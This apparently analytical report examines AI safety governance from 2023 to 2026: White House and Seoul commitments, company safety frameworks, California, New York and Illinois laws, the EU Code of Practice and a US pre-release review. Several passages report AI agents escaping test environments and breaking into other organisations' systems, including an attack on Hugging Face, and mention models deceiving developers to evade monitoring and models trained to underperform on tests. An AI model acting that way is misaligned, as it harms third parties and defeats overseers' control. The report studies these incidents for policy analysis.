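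Many of the most serious accidents are too rare for statistical study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 serious accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years of operation, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than four. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for a similar study. A programme that reduces falls and cut hands by 9 per cent may do nothing to prevent a once-in-a-century explosion, because the two often have different causes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite the BP refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, as one example of senior managers paying too little attention to the risk of such disasters.

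### Comparing codes, comments and rules within one industry

A fairer test would compare two of the tiers among similar firms, ideally with an agency assigning firms to tiers at random. The studies of Responsible Care come close for voluntary codes, since members and non-members worked under the same laws, but their comparison did not include non-binding comments from a regulator.

Workplace safety is a promising field for comparing advice with enforcement, because some agencies make both enforcement visits that can lead to fines and consultation visits in which an adviser suggests improvements. Foley, Fan and colleagues studied the effects of both in Washington State. But employers who invite an adviser probably care more about safety than those who don't, so the two groups may differ before anyone visits. An agency could avoid this problem by assigning its visits by lottery, as California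 did. It would send half the chosen workplaces a letter that they had to answer, and give the other half an ordinary inspection with possible fines.

Congress may soon make a rougher comparison possible. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB made two urgent recommendations about keeping helicopters and airliners apart near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 more when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later it said the country was no closer to closing many of the safety gaps behind the collision, and it urged Congress to agree on a final bill. If Congress makes only some of the 50 recommendations binding, researchers could compare how quickly recipients carry out the binding and non-binding ones. They would have to allow for how Congress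 chose which to make binding, since it might pick the measures that airlines and the army opposed least.

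## What AI developers have promised and what the law requires of them

The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care had a list of practices to follow, but until 2005 no outsider had to check whether they followed them. Frontier AI developers were in a similar position in 2023, when they made their first joint promises to the US government. Since then, many have written safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

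### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the eight promises. The companies would:

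1. have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangers, such as help with making weapons or attacking computers;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run the model;
4. reward outsiders who find weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
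6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

At first the promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company whose next model was slightly less powerful than GPT-4 had promised nothing about that model. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the promises, and only the sixth required them to tell the public anything.

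In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary, but they included a publication deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time.

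### How well the companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

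The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, so the 17 per cent is weak evidence of poor security and better evidence that outsiders can't check the promise. Wang and colleagues also point out that the promise to protect model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Some other questions, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, were hard to answer because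 the promises were vague.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. The researchers did not score companies that didn't sign, or the signatories before they signed, and a large developer might have tested its models for weapons risks anyway. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after, say, six months on what they have done about each promise. That would come fairly close to a duty to respond, because a company with nothing to report would have to say so or be seen not to publish a report.

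### What the frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management.

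Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
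| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The benchmark is demanding, and SaferAI helped write it. It also measures what the documents contain, so a company with careful engineers but a short framework would score poorly. The peer ceiling is a partial answer to the complaint that the standard is unrealistic, because it counts only commitments that at least one company had already put in writing.

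For holding a company to its promises, the wording of its framework matters more than its total score. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable test. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps, including a pause in development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause and then carries on, nobody can show that it broke its word. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may serve better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

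They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, and that when a company published no change log, outsiders had trouble telling sensible updates from weakened commitments.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

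Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. A pause by one company does not change its rivals' models, and the company may lose the influence it hoped to use for safety. A promise that the company no longer intends to keep also has little value, and outsiders could learn more from regular risk reports than from a pledge that might never apply.

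One objection is that a pledge that lapses when competition is close protects least when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether Anthropic had a significant lead, since that depends partly on models its rivals have not released. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies could weaken their standards together if each measured its risks against its competitors'. The news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

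A US reactor company that drops a commitment the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on is supposed to tell the agency. Anthropic had no similar duty to notify a regulator, but since 1 January 2026 California law had required a developer of its size to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody had the power to find the justification insufficient.

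### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some reports and commentary call the same text the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Trump posted the document under the first name, and the second is its title. The provisions that The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes under the second name match other accounts of the accord.

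The text is only about a page long. It commits each company to four layers of control, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises them:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes any problems;
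- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The wording about break-ins followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

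The accord addresses a weakness that SaferAI had found in the frameworks, the lack of anyone independent to check the company's decisions. An external auditor would write findings about a particular company, much as a regulator's inspector does, and the board committee would have to make sure the company acted on them. But none of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to the government or the public. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

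The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. It also argues that public promises may give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, grounds to punish a signatory that breaks them. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", the accord's word, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It notes that a new developer could decline to sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six signatories.

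Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to its text, turning the measures into law may make sense "over time." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set dates. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account, which listed SpaceX instead of xAI.

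| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor the alignment of models and keep them from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

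These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none, and a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But companies have to hire the auditor a month before they need to settle their minimum standards, so the first auditors may have little to audit against. The White House announced no date for a first audit report.

### State laws that turn a framework into a duty

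Three states now require large developers to have a framework, and California has also passed laws about auditors of AI companies. A state official or an auditor can object that a company has not followed its framework, but it is much harder for anyone to object that the framework itself is too weak.

| Law | When it applies | Who checks | Can anyone find the framework inadequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
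| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | Probably only if it leaves out a required subject |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | State authorities | Probably the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General | The audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework |
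| California SB 813 | Criteria for auditors due by 1 May 2027 | A state-approved auditor, if the company hires one | The auditor might, but the audit is optional |

**California SB 53.** The law's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful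 human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and how it uses outside assessors, but the law requires the developer only to describe its approach to each. If a company's framework promises a test for bioweapons knowledge before every release, the company breaks the law by skipping the test. If it runs the test but has set the threshold so high that no model is ever likely to reach it, it has probably complied. An official can object when a framework omits the required thresholds, but has no standard for judging how strict they should be.

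The Attorney General can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For any company the duty covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Damage to its reputation and to its position in later lawsuits would probably worry it more.

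They also exempted false statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds, and they moved assessments of models that companies use internally out of public view. Large developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must keep the summaries confidential. The law doesn't require the office to comment on them, or developers to respond if it comments.

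Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lawmakers also narrowed this definition, so most of its categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt as a result. Break-ins like the ones Anthropic reported would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Nuclear and aviation regulators find many problems through near misses, but an office that receives reports mainly after people have been harmed will learn little from them.

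SB 53 may also encourage developers to promise less. Before it took effect, a company risked little by writing an ambitious framework and falling short. Now the Attorney General can enforce every definite commitment, while a statement that a company "may consider" a measure remains almost impossible to breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reliance on written commitments gave reactor companies a similar reason for caution. SB 53 partly offsets this incentive by requiring companies to publicly justify material changes, including deleted promises.

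**New York and Illinois.** DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois. All three require covered developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central duty is so close to California's that New York officials will presumably find it just as hard to object when a company faithfully follows a framework that requires too little.

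Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with other states' reliance on documents that developers write about themselves. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the act sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, so outsiders should learn something from each audit. Most of the act applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

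Illinois auditors check each developer against its own framework, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Two developers could therefore both pass, one with strict thresholds and the other with hardly any. Responsible Care's certifiers applied one code to the whole industry, and even they made no measurable difference. Unlike Responsible Care, the Illinois audits are backed by law. They may also reveal promises too vague for an auditor to test, and publishing such a finding would embarrass the company even if it had broken no rule.

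**California's laws on auditors.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors, but neither law requires AI companies to commission an audit. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI companies' compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any deficiencies and the steps to fix them, and state whether the company kept to its internal safety standards.

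SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. To join it, an auditor must show the state that it knows how to assess AI risks and which measurements to use. Of the four laws, SB 813 comes closest to letting an outsider judge the safeguards themselves, because these auditors bring their own methods instead of relying only on the company's document. But a company can decline to hire one, or hire one and ignore its advice. The main benefit of an audit to the company is that, if someone sues over harm that a model caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives a company less reason to act than a British Approved Code of Practice does.

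On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the deadlines in both laws. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers and independently check their frameworks and risk assessments, and whether developers should have to report losses of control that SB 53 does not cover.

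## Who reviews AI safety frameworks now, and what becomes of the comments

Officials in California, New York and Illinois can object when a developer breaks its own safety framework, but they have little basis for objecting to a framework that requires too little. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger basis for such objections, because it receives most leading developers' frameworks and can fall back on binding powers. In the United States, security agencies examine some models before release under an officially voluntary arrangement. Developers sometimes invite independent evaluators to check their work, and OpenAI has published one set of evaluators' recommendations with its responses.

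### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that come with the strongest capabilities and could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

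The Act leaves companies a good deal of room in how they assess a risk. To fill in the detail, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published it on 10 July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that did, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

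Signatories of the safety chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to write a safety framework, follow it and notify the AI Office of it. The framework must include:

- the criteria by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons for choosing them;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far;
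- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on decisions to develop or release a model and, if so, by what process.

The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It also reports to the AI Office on the measures it has applied to each model. Whenever it updates the framework, it must log what it changed and why.

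The Code gives the AI Office a standard for criticising a weak framework, since signatories promise a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art" and must justify their thresholds. If most signatories tested for a particular danger and one did not, staff could tell that company its framework was not state-of-the-art. SB 53 gives its enforcers no such standard. The Code's standard is vague, though, and depends partly on what the leading companies do. If they all relaxed their thresholds, the standard might weaken too.

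The companies also make many choices that a reader of their reports could mistake for technical ones. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous task, the testers could not tell whether it was unable or only unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success at the task, so its results were more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. This choice was defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but the Code does not require companies to mark such choices as judgements, so a regulator may not notice them and comment.

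### Why companies sign

Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

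In this respect the Code works like a British Approved Code of Practice. It gives companies a stronger incentive to join than Responsible Care did, because a chemical company that left Responsible Care did not face closer questioning by a regulator as a result. An AI company can withdraw its signature at any time, but Article 55 would still apply to it.

In the guidance, the Commission also acknowledged that signatories might need time to put everything into practice, and said it would treat those that had not yet done so as acting in good faith. This leniency was reasonable in July 2025, when the Code was only weeks old, but it becomes harder to justify as time passes.

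### Dialogue first, then binding powers

The duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff clarify questions and try to improve how the companies assess and reduce risks. These dialogues remain the Commission's first choice, and it said they would continue after August 2026 and might intensify.

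The dialogues are the nearest thing in the EU to regulator comments. Staff presumably suggest changes, and a developer could decline one if it had another way of complying. But the Commission has described the dialogues only in general terms, without mentioning a duty to answer suggestions in writing or giving an example of a change that a developer accepted or refused. The Act requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, which is a weaker duty than having to give reasons by a fixed date. Outsiders also cannot compare a company's promises with its conduct, as they can with the Secretary of Energy's when the DNFSB publishes the Secretary's replies.

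Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use three powers if dialogue is not enough.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code |
| 93 | Ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

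A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, a provider that refuses access to a model risks a fine. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

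The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask for new safeguards only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. After such an evaluation, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

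For example, if an evaluation found that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and its developer offered to keep a biology feature switched off until it had a better filter, the Commission could make that offer binding. Reactor companies' commitments to the NRC were not binding. The developer would also gain, because the case would close on terms it proposed. It would have a reason to offer as little as the Commission would accept, but that is less of a worry than an offer it could later drop.

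The power to request information may be weaker than it looks. The Commission can make a simple request or demand answers by formal decision. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a draft in which the member states excused providers from answering a simple request, but exposed them to fines if they supplied distorted data. EU competition law draws much the same line. If that wording became law, a company could ignore a simple request, but would risk a formal decision requiring it to answer. The draft also removed a requirement that the AI Office open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, leaving the decision to its discretion. Similar discretion allowed regulators to wait too long at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank.

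### The requests since August 2026

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, under the heading "Simple request for information". They went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected companies to have used the previous year to prepare their documents, and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

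Later requests concerned that summer's break-ins. On 9 July an OpenAI agent in a cybersecurity test began attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after reaching the internet through an unknown flaw in its test environment. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three break-ins by its Claude models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The companies had disclosed these incidents voluntarily, but the Commission reportedly considered their accounts insufficient. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission consulted its panel of scientific experts on 9 October and then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models.

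The companies answered, and on 6 November the AI Office sent both of them further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the reason was that companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

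The November questions were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Here the Commission was questioning a particular judgement by OpenAI, which had disclosed this problem with Astra but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

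On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had announced no finding and requested no measure. If it does open proceedings, its requests for information will have worked rather like the 50.54(f) letters the NRC uses to collect facts for a possible order.

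### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The companies have a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not cover the break-ins, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some legal experts agree. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported a Commission official's answer that the Act does not apply during testing, but starts to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

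That reading is appealing because a model that attacks a company's servers can do the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But it seems to make the law depend on how a test turns out. A developer would be free to run a badly secured test and would come under the Act only if the model escaped, when it would be too late for the AI Office to comment on the test's security. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

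The Code may support the second approach. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it goes on the market. The Commission could tell them they had not done what they signed up to. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act and can't extend it, so a court might still side with the companies.

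### The AI Office's own information

Even with clear legal powers, the AI Office can only question companies about things it has noticed. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of watching developments at the frontier. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and recommended a channel for whistleblowers. According to Mätzler, the office has since opened such a channel, along with a tool for complaints. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

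In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and two other organisations urged the EU to build the capacity to verify information such as evaluation results and how much computing power a company used. The companies' most demanding duties currently rest on their own declarations. The organisations also want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Verification seems more urgent, because Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for new safeguards, and an office that can't run a convincing evaluation will find it hard to ask for them.

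### The American review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It sets up a voluntary review, whereas an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

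Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they don't have to, and developers don't have to respond. The review also covers less than a safety framework does. It measures cyber capabilities, so it leaves out a developer's thresholds for biological weapons, and officials examine the model, not the company's plan for managing it.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models. Events that summer led some observers to doubt that the provision meant much in practice.

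| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 8 July | The administration gives OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch |
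| Early August | The administration completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

The shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

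### A licence in all but name?

The main argument that the voluntary review has become an unwritten licence comes from Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he works on technology policy. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but he argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI took note of them.

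The dates fit this account. If the shutdown began on 12 June and lasted 19 days, it was still in force on 26 June, when OpenAI agreed to limit its release, and nobody outside the government could know when it would end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI was in much the same position as the carmakers in Parrillo's study, for whom delay was the main threat.

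A rough calculation shows how likely a shutdown would have to be to justify accepting the request. Suppose that a new model would earn the same amount every day, that accepting delays those sales by 12 days, and that refusing risks a 19-day shutdown. The developer should accept if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 12 in 19, or about 63 per cent. In reality OpenAI would probably have accepted at much lower odds, because a limited release still brings in some money and a shutdown cuts off customers who have already built products on a model. It may also have agreed to keep the government's goodwill, or because it was itself concerned about what GPT-5.6 could do.

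The argument that the framework works as a licence has two weaknesses. First, the government restricted Anthropic's models under export control law, not the new order, and before the framework existed, so the episode shows only that the government had a reserve power. Second, the argument rests on two companies in one summer, and a developer whose models are weaker at cyberattacks may never hear from the NSA. Conner himself accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the president a power to restrict models temporarily.

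The newsletter essay *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* makes a better argument about the framework itself, because it does not depend on the export controls. The government helps choose the partners who get a model early, which gives companies a commercial reason to take part. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The essay also considers whether the framework could instead become irrelevant because nothing forces companies to use it. The GPT-5.6 release makes that seem less likely, at least for the leading companies.

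On the evidence so far, the review worked in practice like a licensing requirement for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI changed its launch and waited for approval. It is too early to say whether this will be true of most models. The review gives a developer less legal protection than licensing would. A reactor company that receives an NRC order is told what the agency alleges and can demand a hearing, whereas a developer in the voluntary review has no published standard to meet, and the order behind the review creates no rights that the developer could enforce in court.

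### How much of the review needs to be secret

The government has a good case for classifying the benchmark. A published list of the tests would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score low on those tests while remaining dangerous. Published results would show thieves which company's model was most worth stealing. Developers may also be more willing to hand over unreleased models if officials keep them confidential, and the order provides for protection of their intellectual property.

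This argument does not extend to the procedure. De Mooy, a policy consultant who accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, points to export controls on encryption. For decades the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the key lengths at which its rules applied, so companies could work out their own obligations. She argues that officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, how long the review may last and its possible outcomes. The order gives the government up to 30 days, but De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. About 100 organisations have early access, and the criteria for choosing them are also unpublished.

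De Mooy also wants developers to receive a written explanation of any restriction, with narrow redactions, and a chance to appeal to another authority. This would put the duty to give reasons on the government. That seems right here, because the developer is being asked to change its plans and can't reply usefully to an unexplained objection. Secrecy has also spread beyond the benchmark. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The public can see that OpenAI accepted a request but can't see whether the request made anyone safer.

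### What evaluators recommended and what developers did

Outside evaluators have no authority over a developer, but they have produced the clearest public record of recommendations and answers. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Because it couldn't take the weights back once released, OpenAI first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They received a draft paper and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers in a one-hour session.

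The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, according to its model card, its published account of the models' tests and safeguards.

| | Acted on | Not acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All | 11 | 11 | 22 |

OpenAI acted on three-quarters of the urgent recommendations and a fifth of the others. That is a better sign than the overall rate of half, because a company picking only the easy items would probably have done more of the minor ones. But these figures are OpenAI's own count, and they include both a new test of whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures, which took substantial work, and changes that only clarified the paper's wording.

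OpenAI explained some of its refusals in the model card. For example, it declined to remove the ProtocolQA test from its criteria for judging biological risk, although a reviewer had objected that the test only partly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal it would otherwise lack, and that changing its criteria just before a release was out of scope. Outsiders can dispute the first reason on its merits, but the second suggests that comments on a framework need to arrive well before a launch. The EU's two-week minimum between a finished framework and a release may be too short for that.

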